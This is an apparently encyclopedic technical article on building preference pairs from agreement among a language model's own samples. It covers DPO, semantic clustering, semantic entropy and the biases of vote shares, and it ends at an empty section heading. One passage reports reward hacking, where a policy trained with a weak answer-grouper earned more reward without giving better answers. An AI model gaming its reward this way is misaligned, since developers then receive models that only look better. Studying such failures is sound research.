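# Labelling preference pairs by agreement among a model's own answers

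## What is a preference pair, and why label one by agreement?

Labelling preference pairs by agreement turns a language model's own answers into training data for it, with no person judging them. A program draws many answers to the same question, groups the ones that mean the same thing, and takes the largest group as probably correct. It then pairs an answer from that group with one from outside it and marks the first as better. Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers, or to train the language model itself. The method is cheap and works on questions whose answers nobody has written down. Its obvious weakness is that the largest group can be wrong, because counting matching answers measures only how concentrated the model's output is.

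### Sampling, pairs and reward models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text (a word or part of a word). To produce an answer, software picks a piece at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The same prompt can therefore give a different answer each time. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely piece, and at higher values it picks unlikely pieces more often. One complete output drawn this way is a *sample*. The model that produces the samples is the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and it may itself be in training.

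A *preference pair* is a prompt with two responses, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard arrangement, in which the policy writes two answers and a human labeller picks the better one. Labellers compare answers instead of writing them because, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The labels only rank the two answers against each other, so both may be wrong.

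A *reward model* takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually build one by adding a final layer with one output to an existing language model. The difficulty is that the data contain no numbers to learn from, only choices. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to infer the strength of sports teams from match results, supplies the link. It sets the probability that response A beats response B to the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

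$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training then adjusts the reward model so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible. For one pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.82 that A wins. If A is labelled as the chosen response, the loss is 0.20 and training changes little. If B is labelled as the chosen response, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes the score difference in the other direction about four and a half times as strongly. The formula is the same whether or not the label is right. It uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities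 unchanged.

### From pairs to a trained policy

Once the reward model is trained, the usual next step is reinforcement learning. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This works, but it is complicated and often unstable.

*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the usual goal, high reward minus the drift penalty, and worked out which policy would be optimal for any given reward. They then turned the result around to express the reward in terms of the policy. A response's reward comes out as a constant times the logarithm of how much more probable the optimal policy makes it than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences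 between two responses to the same prompt, so that last term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the chosen response, $y^-$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the policy to that copy. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the implied probability that the chosen response wins is one half. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta$ at 0.5 the implied probability rises to two thirds. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response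 and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly.

A vote among samples can also provide the reward for reinforcement learning, without any pairs. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on unlabelled test questions using a *majority-vote reward*, which gives a sample 1 if its answer matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

### Why labels are scarce

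Human comparisons cost money, and estimates of how much vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that each human-annotated pair took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70; the whole effort took about nine months with fewer than 20 annotators. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that commissioning one human example costs about $1.30, compared with one or two cents for an example that language models write and label. Checking facts costs more: in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) cite a cost of about $2,000 for professionals to check 505 short biographies, at about nine minutes each. Lambert puts a smaller contract for a company buying preference data in bulk at half a million dollars.

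Human labels are expensive, and they are not fully reliable either. *Human or Synthetic?* reports that when two of its researchers independently judged the same 50 comparisons per task, they agreed on 80% for helpfulness but only 60% for summaries, though 50 is a small sample.

Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models on human or synthetic pairs bought with equal budgets. At every budget up to 1,000 dollars, the synthetic pairs did at least as well. Human pairs became competitive for helpfulness only at 13,000 dollars, and for summaries they did not become competitive at any budget tested. To label the synthetic pairs, a language-model judge compared each pair of responses 32 times, and the majority verdict became the label. On average, about 92% of the judge's votes on a helpfulness pair matched the majority. Banerjee and colleagues warn that a judge can be very consistent without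 sharing human preferences. The same warning applies to votes among answers.

Some fields can do without human comparison. In mathematics, a program can mark a correct solution as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected if it has a *gold label*, a correct answer from a trusted source outside the model. Many problems have no gold label. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) list creative writing, open-ended questions and complex tasks for AI agents among the areas without automatic checks. They also note that human evaluation gets more expensive as outputs get longer, and that on expert-level tasks, evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors.

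Agreement helps more with some of these than with others. Two good poems on the same subject need not resemble each other, so counting matches among poems is a poor way to measure their quality. Voting best suits questions that have one right answer which nobody has supplied, such as a newly written mathematics problem. It only requires the model to answer the question again, whereas the alternative of having the model grade its own solutions is less reliable on hard problems. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that language models are poor judges of their own correctness on such problems.

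### From pseudo-labels to votes

Training a model on its own best guesses is an older idea than today's language models. In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits when only a few of the images had labels. For each unlabelled image, Lee took the digit to which the network currently gave the highest probability, called a *pseudo-label*, and trained on it as if it were the true one. Lee recomputed the pseudo-labels at every update and gradually raised their weight in the loss from zero, so that bad early guesses would do little damage. Test error fell from 8.57% to 5.03% with 600 labelled images, and from 21.89% to 16.15% with 100. According to *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024), this was the first use of the technique in deep learning for images, and most later work on learning from partly labelled data builds on it.

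Lee attributed the method's success to its effect on certainty. Training on pseudo-labels makes a network more certain of its predictions, which means it lowers their entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. This helps if the data form clusters, with images of the same digit close together and few images in between, because greater certainty then moves the boundaries between classes into the gaps. Certainty and accuracy rose together on handwritten digits, but that result depended on the data as much as on the method.

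A digit classifier assigns a probability to each of its ten possible outputs. A language model can reach an answer such as "25" through countless chains of reasoning, and it does not directly compute their total probability. We can estimate that total by sampling many outputs and taking the fraction that end in "25".

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this into a method for answering questions. They prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled several complete solutions, discarded the reasoning and returned the most frequent final answer. The technique is called *self-consistency* or majority voting. In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM model chose the most likely word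 at each step, it left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions used different reasoning and both reached the correct answer, 25.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, voting over 40 samples raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. UL2, a much weaker model, improved from 4.1% to 7.3%. Weighting each vote by the probability that PaLM assigned to the whole solution, adjusted for length, gave 74.1%, no better than a plain count. Wang and colleagues also found that answers tended to be more accurate on questions where more of the samples agreed, and they suggested using the method to generate training data.

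Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, did so within months. They sampled 32 solutions per question from PaLM, kept the ones that reached the majority answer, and trained the model to reproduce them. They used no gold labels and noted that the majority answer was "not necessarily a correct answer". With voting both before and after training, accuracy rose from 74.4% to 82.1% on GSM8K and from 90.0% to 94.4% on OpenBookQA, a science quiz. The models are long obsolete, and the results matter now mainly because they showed that training on majority answers could improve a model beyond what voting alone achieved.

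Preference pairs use the losing solutions, which Huang and colleagues threw away, as the rejected side. In 2023, Tian and colleagues built an early version for biographies and medical answers. They broke each text into factual claims, turned each claim into a question, and sampled 20 answers to each question. They scored each claim by the share of answers in the largest group of matching answers, and the text with the higher average score became the chosen one for DPO. Another version of their method, which checked claims against Wikipedia, was the only one that both increased correct statements and reduced incorrect ones. The agreement-based version fell just short of doing both.

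*Self-training Large Language Models through Knowledge Detection* (2024) describes a simpler scheme, which prefers the response that contradicts the others least over the one that contradicts them most. There too, giving the model a relevant document to check against worked substantially better. Since outside evidence beat agreement in both studies, agreement is useful mainly when no such evidence is available. Prasad and colleagues then built pairs directly from vote counts on mathematics and logic puzzles. In the same year, *TTRL* and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) used majority-vote rewards, recomputing the majority as the policy changed, much as Lee's network recomputed its pseudo-labels. *Semantic Voting* (2025) points out that such work had mostly been limited to answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

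### The procedure and its assumption

In an example from Huang and colleagues, a family orders a 10-dollar appetizer and four 20-dollar main courses, then tips 20%, and a model has to work out the total. Its three sampled answers are 108, 96 and 108 dollars.

1. **Sample.** Draw a number of complete outputs from the policy for one prompt. Prasad and colleagues took votes over 8 samples per mathematics problem and Zuo and colleagues over 64, where this example has three.
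2. **Group.** Put samples whose answers mean the same thing into one *semantic cluster*. Here the two 108s form one cluster and the 96 another.
3. **Measure.** Compute each cluster's share of the samples, two thirds and one third. The answer of the largest cluster is the *majority answer*, even when its share is below one half.
4. **Pair.** Mark a response from the largest cluster as chosen and one from a different cluster as rejected. The difference between their shares, one third here, is the *vote margin*.
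5. **Train.** Fit a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, or train the policy on them with DPO.

The pair comes out right in this case, since 108 is the correct total. The second sample left out the appetizer.

Labelling by agreement assumes that correct answers agree with each other more than wrong ones do. When a question has one right answer, different lines of sound reasoning all reach it, but different mistakes can lead to different answers. Leaving out the appetizer makes the bill 96 dollars, leaving out the tip makes it 90, and tipping on the main courses alone makes it 106. Wang and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis, and Prasad and colleagues make the same case for their pairs, arguing that a model's mistakes are often random and so rarely agree.

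If the assumption holds, the vote can succeed even when the policy is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the case of a model that is correct on only 30% of samples. Suppose the other 70% divides evenly among ten wrong answers. In 40 samples, the right answer then gets about 12 votes and each wrong one about three, so the vote nearly always picks the right answer. The method needs the correct answer to be more probable than any single wrong answer. That condition can fail. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a majority sometimes reflects a bias that many samples share.

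## How are answers that mean the same thing grouped together?

The way answers are grouped can change which one gets the most votes. Suppose a model answers a probability question ten times. Two samples end in "1/2", two in "0.5", one in "one half", three in "1/3" and two in "1/4". A program that counts identical strings picks 1/3, with three votes. A program that treats the first three spellings as the same number picks 1/2, with five.

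Strict grouping methods tend to *over-split*, spreading answers with the same meaning over several clusters, as the string count did here. This does the most harm to the answer with the most spellings. Loose methods tend to *over-merge*, putting answers with different meanings into one cluster and adding their votes together.

### Extracting and normalising the final answer

Short answers are the easiest to group. Researchers prompt the model to put its final answer in a marked place, such as the box used by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*. A program extracts the answer without the reasoning and normalises it by changing capitals to lower case, removing spaces and converting variant characters to a standard form. Identical strings then form a cluster. The program can do this in one pass over the samples, without comparing them in pairs, because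 it only keeps a tally for each distinct string.

Nearly all of a normaliser's mistakes are over-splitting, which means putting equivalent answers in separate groups. *TinyV* (2025) catalogues correct answers that rule-based checkers reject, including "f(x)=2x" for lacking a space before the x, and an interval ending in "∞" instead of "+∞". Another rule can fix each of these, but rules cover only the variations a programmer foresaw. For example, a normaliser will merge "one half" with "0.5" only if it has a rule for numbers written as words.

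### Checking symbolic equality

For mathematical answers, a program can parse two answers into expressions and use algebra software to test whether they are equal, which groups "1/2" with "0.5" without a special rule. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a sensible procedure that compares the strings first and calls the symbolic checker, an open-source program named Math-Verify, only if they differ. The checker can still fail on unusual formatting or on problems with several answers, and parsing sometimes alters an expression.

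Grouping this way requires comparing answers in pairs. Ten samples make 45 pairs, but the program can merge identical strings first. The ten samples above contain five distinct strings, which make only ten pairs, and each comparison takes little compute.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three such checkers on model answers to mathematics problems, comparing each answer with a gold label. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, was above 99%. Recall, the share of right answers that the checkers accepted, averaged 86% and fell to 78% on the hardest of four datasets. Typical misses were failures to match 0.5π with 90° and "3 hours" with "180 minutes". *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives an even simpler example, in which the algebra library SymPy failed to match −4ni with −4in because the order of the symbols and the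 typesetting of the i differed.

A vote applies the same check to two samples instead of a sample and a gold label, so it should also produce few false merges and many false splits. The problem grows with model ability, since Huang, Zeng and colleagues found lower recall on answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

### Two-way entailment

Algebra can't show whether two answers written as sentences mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses entailment instead. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers count as equivalent if each entails the other. The comparison has to include the question, because an answer such as "Paris" is not a claim on its own. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

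The procedure uses DeBERTa, a language model trained to classify pairs of sentences and much smaller than the model that writes the answers. DeBERTa receives the question with answer A, then the question with answer B, and outputs "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". Each comparison takes two runs, with the order swapped in the second, and the answers match only if both runs output "entailment".

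Kuhn and colleagues checked the classifier against 300 hand-labelled cases from each of two datasets. It was right on 92.7% of the cases from trivia questions and about 95% of those from questions about a given passage. When they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, its accuracy fell to 61% in a further check of 100 cases, because many of the answers were nonsensical strings of words. A higher temperature gives more varied answers to vote on, but past some point the classifier can no longer group them reliably.

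The typical mistake is to separate answers that differ in their level of detail. In an example from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), a model had to say when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One sample gave 1998 and two gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the strict rule put the answers in two clusters even though they hardly disagree. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes a similar failure with two accurate accounts of heating ice that present the information in different orders.

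For claims in biographies, Farquhar and colleagues loosened the rule so that two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This groups "1998" with "1 October 1998", but it creates a new problem when a program turns the pairwise judgements into clusters.

### The greedy algorithm and the order of the samples

A judgement about two answers does not yet give clusters. Kuhn and colleagues build them with a greedy algorithm, which places each sample once and never moves it:

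1. Put the first sample into a cluster of its own.
2. Take the next sample and compare it with the first member of each existing cluster in turn.
3. At the first match, add the sample to that cluster and stop comparing.
4. If no cluster matches, start a new one with this sample.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no samples remain.

Suppose the ten samples arrive in the order 1/2, 0.5, 1/3, one half, 1/3, 1/4, 1/2, 1/3, 0.5, 1/4. The second sample joins the first after one comparison. The third doesn't match the first cluster, so it starts a second, and the sixth matches neither of those, so it starts a third. Grouping all ten samples takes 14 comparisons, whereas checking every pair would take 45. If all ten answers differed, the greedy algorithm would also need 45, and its worst case for $n$ samples is $n(n-1)/2$. There are usually few clusters, though. In the trivia experiments of Kuhn and colleagues,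 ten answers fell into 1.9 clusters on average when the model answered the question correctly and 3.9 when it did not.

Comparing a sample with only one member of each cluster requires fewer comparisons, but it assumes that matching is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Sameness of meaning is transitive, but a classifier's judgements may not be, and matching under the looser entailment rule is not. For example, under that rule "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", but those two dates contradict each other.

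| Order of arrival | Resulting clusters |
|---|---|
| 1998, 1 October 1998, 3 March 1998 | all three together |
| 1 October 1998, 1998, 3 March 1998 | {1 October 1998, 1998} and {3 March 1998} |
| 3 March 1998, 1998, 1 October 1998 | {3 March 1998, 1998} and {1 October 1998} |

The same three answers can produce a unanimous vote, a win for October or a win for March, depending on the order in which the program draws them. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters may depend on order, but they found no noticeable problem when they inspected the outputs. That is reassuring for one-line answers to trivia questions, where most pairs clearly match or clearly differ, but order is more likely to cause problems when answers differ in detail.

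Other ways of comparing answers change the problem without solving it. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) let a sample join a cluster if it matches any member. Under the looser entailment rule, one vague answer could then bring two contradictory precise answers into the same cluster. In the second row of the table, March would match the bare year and so join October. Requiring a match with every member would keep the two dates apart but take more comparisons, and the year would still join whichever date came first.

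### A language model as judge

A general-purpose language model can replace the small classifier. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asked whether the first entailed the second. They chose this method for sentence-length answers because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports that OpenAI's o3, asked to output "Equivalent" or "Not Equivalent", could handle the kinds of expression that SymPy could not. Each comparison takes one call to a language model, or two if the method checks both directions.

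Model judges are more flexible than rules but less precise. Huang, Zeng and their colleagues tested them on answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted. A general reasoning model with seven billion parameters reached 79% precision and 59% recall on these answers, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained specifically to compare answers reached 90% and 86%. The best arrangement applied the rules first and used a model only when they found no match. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge without that special training, this raised recall by about three points over rules alone and kept precision above 98%. The same order makes sense for grouping, since rules can identify the easy matches with very little computation.

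Zhang and colleagues used that trained judge to group 12 samples per prompt during reinforcement learning, and rewarded each sample by the fraction of the 12 that fell in its cluster. Their method took 5% to 18% longer than training on gold labels across three model sizes. They had first tried DeBERTa for the grouping, but it did so badly that training suffered frequent *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns more reward without giving better answers. This is unsurprising, because any false merge enlarges a cluster and so raises the reward for the samples in it. Trained judges can also fail. In tests by Huang, Zeng and colleagues, empty characters or garbled text easily fooled trained judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

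A judge can also fail on a whole prompt at once. *DeepPrune* (2025) uses a judge to group unfinished solutions, which avoids completing dozens that lead to the same answer. The judge may call most pairs equivalent, which puts nearly all the solutions in one cluster, or call every pair different, which leaves each solution in its own cluster. *DeepPrune* limits the effect of the first error by completing at most 20 solutions from the largest cluster. In the second case, it treats the judgments as wrong and completes 32 solutions drawn from the whole set. In both cases, the final vote counts the answers that the completed solutions actually reach.

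### Distances between embeddings

An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers that act as coordinates, placing texts with similar meanings near each other. To group answers, a program embeds each one and clusters those that lie within some threshold distance. Ten answers require ten runs of the embedding model, plus some quick arithmetic to compute the 45 distances between them.

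McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared this with entailment in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. With help from GPT-4 Turbo, they wrote 131 questions that each had several correct answers, such as a request to name a piece by Beethoven. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and a person sorted the answers by meaning. The table gives results for questions on which the person found more than one group. Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs on which the method and the person agreed. Normalised mutual information compares the groupings as wholes and runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

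| Method | Pairwise agreement | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, language model as judge | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Entailment, small classifier | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, threshold 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, threshold 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Embeddings, threshold 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings, threshold 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.27 |

With a tight threshold, grouping answers by their embeddings matches human grouping nearly as well as grouping by entailment does. At three times that threshold, the embedding groups bear little relation to the human ones. A developer can tune the threshold on answers sorted by hand, but a method meant to work without human labels has no such answers.

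The typical mistake is to group answers that are similar but not equivalent. Farquhar and colleagues mention a model that, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave KRAS G12D, which differs by one letter. An embedding model could easily place these two answers closer together than two differently worded versions of the correct one.

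### How a false merge wins the vote

With correct grouping, the ten samples from the start of this section have cluster shares of 0.5 for 1/2, 0.3 for 1/3 and 0.2 for 1/4. If a loose method merged 1/3 with 1/4, the merged cluster would tie with 1/2 at five votes each. If one of the five 1/2 answers had been 1/4 instead, correct grouping would still select 1/2, by four votes to three and three. The loose method would select the merged cluster by six votes to four, even though 1/3 and 1/4 contradict each other. A preference pair built from that vote would mark 1/3 or 1/4 as chosen and 1/2 as rejected.

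Over-merging is probably more dangerous than over-splitting. Over-splitting makes the model look less certain than it is, so a rule that discards prompts with low agreement will remove some of the affected prompts. Over-merging makes the model look more certain than it is, so the resulting bad labels easily pass the same rule.

Grouping answers correctly can still give misleading results when the samples contain no answer. Five replies of "unknown" mean the same thing, so they would form a large cluster. Farquhar and colleagues had this problem with GPT-4's answers about biographies, so they set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

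### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues grouped answers in order to measure uncertainty, and they summarised the clusters in one number. *Semantic entropy* is the entropy of the distribution over meanings:

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c) \log p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability that an answer falls in cluster $c$. The original version adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the sampled texts in each cluster. Farquhar and colleagues also introduced a discrete version for when those probabilities are unavailable. It uses each cluster's share of the sampled answers instead, and it performed about as well.

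The ten samples fall into clusters with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.03 (using natural logarithms). Exact matching would split them into five clusters and give 1.56, because it treats different spellings of the same answer as different answers. Ten samples in one cluster give 0, and ten in separate clusters give 2.30. Low semantic entropy means that the answers are concentrated on few meanings, but it doesn't by itself mean that they are correct.

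Researchers test semantic entropy by measuring how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning.

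Ten samples tend to miss rare answers. McCabe and colleagues showed that the discrete version is therefore too low on average. To correct this, they used a method from ecology that estimates how many species a survey missed based on how many it saw only once. If $k$ clusters appear among $n$ samples and $f$ of them contain a single sample, the estimated total is $kn/(n-f)$. For example, if ten samples form four clusters and two of those clusters have one member, the estimate is five. Their full correction combines this with a second estimate, based on entailment scores, and it reduced the error for every model and dataset they tested. Over-splitting inflates the formula's estimate because it creates single-member clusters.

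### Replacing entailment with embeddings

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether semantic entropy needs entailment. Its method embeds each answer together with its question and tries every number of clusters from two to ten. For each number, an algorithm called K-medoids picks that many actual answers as centres and assigns the rest to the nearest one. The method rejects any grouping in which a cluster's members are, on average, too far from their centre. Among the remaining groupings, it favours compact, well-separated clusters, and it stops adding clusters once the improvement becomes small.

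They compared the new method with six other uncertainty measures on five question-answering datasets and four models, with ten samples per question. It had the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of the 20 settings and beat entailment-based semantic entropy in 16. The gains in AUROC were small, averaging about 0.005 over all 20 settings and reaching at most 0.023, while the reported standard deviations ranged from 0.02 to 0.04. Embeddings therefore seem to have matched entailment overall. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, they did slightly worse for three of the four models.

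The method is awkward to use for labelling preference pairs, for two reasons. Raveendran and colleagues tuned its thresholds separately for each model and dataset, choosing the values that best separated right answers from wrong ones, which requires gold labels. The search also starts at two clusters, so ten differently worded versions of one answer end up in at least two clusters unless their embeddings are practically identical. This matters less for an uncertainty score, because a lopsided split still gives low entropy. But when labelling preference pairs, the program could mark one wording as chosen and another wording of the same answer as rejected.

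## Does a large cluster mean the answer is right?

Suppose the grouping is perfect and a model answers two questions eight times each. On the first, five samples give the right answer and three give different wrong ones. On the second, all eight samples give the same wrong answer. The second question has the larger top cluster, but its pseudo-label is wrong.

A vote provides two separate pieces of information. The size of the largest cluster estimates how concentrated the model's answers are, and the answer in that cluster estimates which answer the model is most likely to give. Only the answer can be right or wrong. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examines this distinction. More samples make both estimates more precise, but they can't correct a model whose most probable answer is wrong. Cluster shares are calculated without the gold label, so any link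 between large clusters and correct answers depends on the model and the questions, and researchers have to measure it.

### The observed share is too high on average

The *true top share* is the probability of the model's most probable answer, which is the share its cluster would approach with unlimited samples. The observed top share, measured from a limited number of samples, overestimates the true top share on average.

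If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers to a question, the true top share is 0.5. The table shows how eight samples can split. Its last column gives the fraction of the 28 pairs of samples that agree.

| Split of the votes | Probability | Observed top share | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–4 | 27% | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 5–3 | 44% | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 6–2 | 22% | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 7–1 | 6% | 0.88 | 0.75 |
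| 8–0 | 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The observed top share can never fall below 0.5 here, because it is the share of whichever answer got more votes. It averages 0.64. A rule that accepts any question with a top share of at least 0.75 would accept this one 29% of the time, although the model is equally likely to give either answer.

The largest observed share is, on average, higher than the true probability of the most probable answer, unless the model always gives the same answer. The observed share of the truly most probable answer is correct on average. The largest observed share is never smaller than that share and is sometimes larger, so its average must be higher. This bias shrinks as the number of samples grows, to about 0.07 with 32 samples in the two-answer example. It also shrinks when one answer has a clear lead. For four answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2,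 0.2 and 0.1, Khanbayov and Kurban calculate a bias of 0.17 with two samples and 0.04 with eight. Scores are therefore most inflated when the leading answers have similar probabilities, which is also when the vote is least reliable.

Eight samples are still common. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses eight per problem to measure confidence on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The paper notes that this measure can only be a multiple of one eighth, and that it measures consistency, not the exact probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

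### Agreeing pairs and held-out samples

Khanbayov and Kurban's unbiased alternative is the fraction of agreeing pairs. With $n$ samples, it is

$$\hat{A} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with the same answer}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

On average, this equals the probability that two new samples would give the same answer, whatever the number of samples. Two new samples both give answer $a$ with probability $P(a)^2$, so the quantity is $A = \sum_a P(a)^2$, the *collision probability*. The calculation doesn't pick a winning answer, so luck in choosing one can't raise the score.

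The collision probability can differ from the true top share. The two are equal in the two-answer example, but for the four answers above the collision probability is 0.34 and the true top share is 0.5. If $\pi$ is the true top share and $A$ is the collision probability, then $\pi^2 \le A \le \pi$. A collision probability of 0.34 therefore shows only that the true top share is between 0.34 and 0.58.

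Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, remove the bias differently. They choose the most common answer in one half of the samples and measure its share of the other half. Because the second half played no part in the choice, this share is an unbiased estimate of the chosen answer's probability, even if another answer is more probable. This estimate is probably more useful for labelling preference pairs, since the chosen answer is the one that goes into the pair. However, only half the samples are used to choose the answer.

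They tested the method on five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with 50 answers per question. The questions came from three difficult sets, among them SimpleQA, whose questions have short factual answers. They checked whether the scores were *calibrated*, meaning that answers with a confidence of about 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. The usual measure is *expected calibration error*. To calculate it, you group questions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of questions in each bin. An error of zero means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin.

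Held-out scoring lowered the error for all 15 combinations of model and question set, but only by 0.006 to 0.020, leaving errors of 0.17 to 0.67. With 50 samples, the upward bias it removes is already small. The larger problem is repeated wrong answers, which held-out scoring doesn't fix. On SimpleQA, Claude's average top share was 0.835, but its accuracy was 48%.

### When a large share guarantees a correct majority

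Some conditions do make a large share conclusive. Khanbayov and Kurban derive one from the way a model's wrong answers are distributed. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct answer and $b$ the probability of the most common wrong one. All the wrong answers together have probability $1-p$. Suppose that no single wrong answer holds more than $1/L$ of that total:

$$b \le \frac{1-p}{L}$$

1. If the model's most probable answer is wrong, the true top share is $b$.
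2. Since $1-p$ is at most 1, $b$ is at most $1/L$.
3. A true top share above $1/L$ is therefore impossible when the most probable answer is wrong, so that answer must be correct.

If no wrong answer has more than half of the total wrong probability, $L$ is 2 and any true share above one half guarantees a correct majority. If no wrong answer has more than a third of that total, a true share above one third is enough.

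In the restaurant problem, where the correct bill is 108 dollars, suppose a model answers 108 with probability 0.3, 96 with 0.4, 90 with 0.2 and 106 with 0.1. The wrong answers total 0.7 and the largest has 0.4, so the biggest $L$ that satisfies the condition is 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, and the guarantee starts at a share of 0.57. The wrong answer 96 wins the vote, but its share of 0.4 is below that threshold. If the model's only mistake were leaving out the appetizer, 96 would have the whole 0.7 and $L$ would be 1.

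At $L = 1$, the condition always holds, because it only requires that no wrong answer have more than the total probability of all wrong answers. The threshold $1/L$ is 1, which no share can exceed, so the guarantee never applies. A single shared mistake can take any share up to 100%.

Calculating $L$ requires the gold label, so nobody can calculate it for a question whose answer is unknown. Khanbayov and Kurban propose measuring $L$ on questions with known answers and applying the resulting threshold to others. They measured it for three models that answer questions about charts. Among questions where the majority was wrong, the median $L$ was 1.33 for two models, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.75, and 1.50 for the third, which corresponds to 0.67. For example, $L$ is 1.33 when all eight answers to a question are wrong and six of them agree.

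Even those thresholds are optimistic. Up to half of the wrong majorities have an $L$ below the median, and in 27% to 31% of them $L$ was exactly 1. A guarantee for every question would have to use the smallest value, which certifies nothing. The threshold also applies to the true top share, and the observed share tends to be higher. The condition explains well why voting works when mistakes are scattered, but these measurements don't supply a safe cut-off. Training can also change how scattered the mistakes are. When Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned one of the models on its own majority answers, its agreement on new kinds of chart rose while its accuracy fell.

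### Agreement and accuracy on redrawn charts

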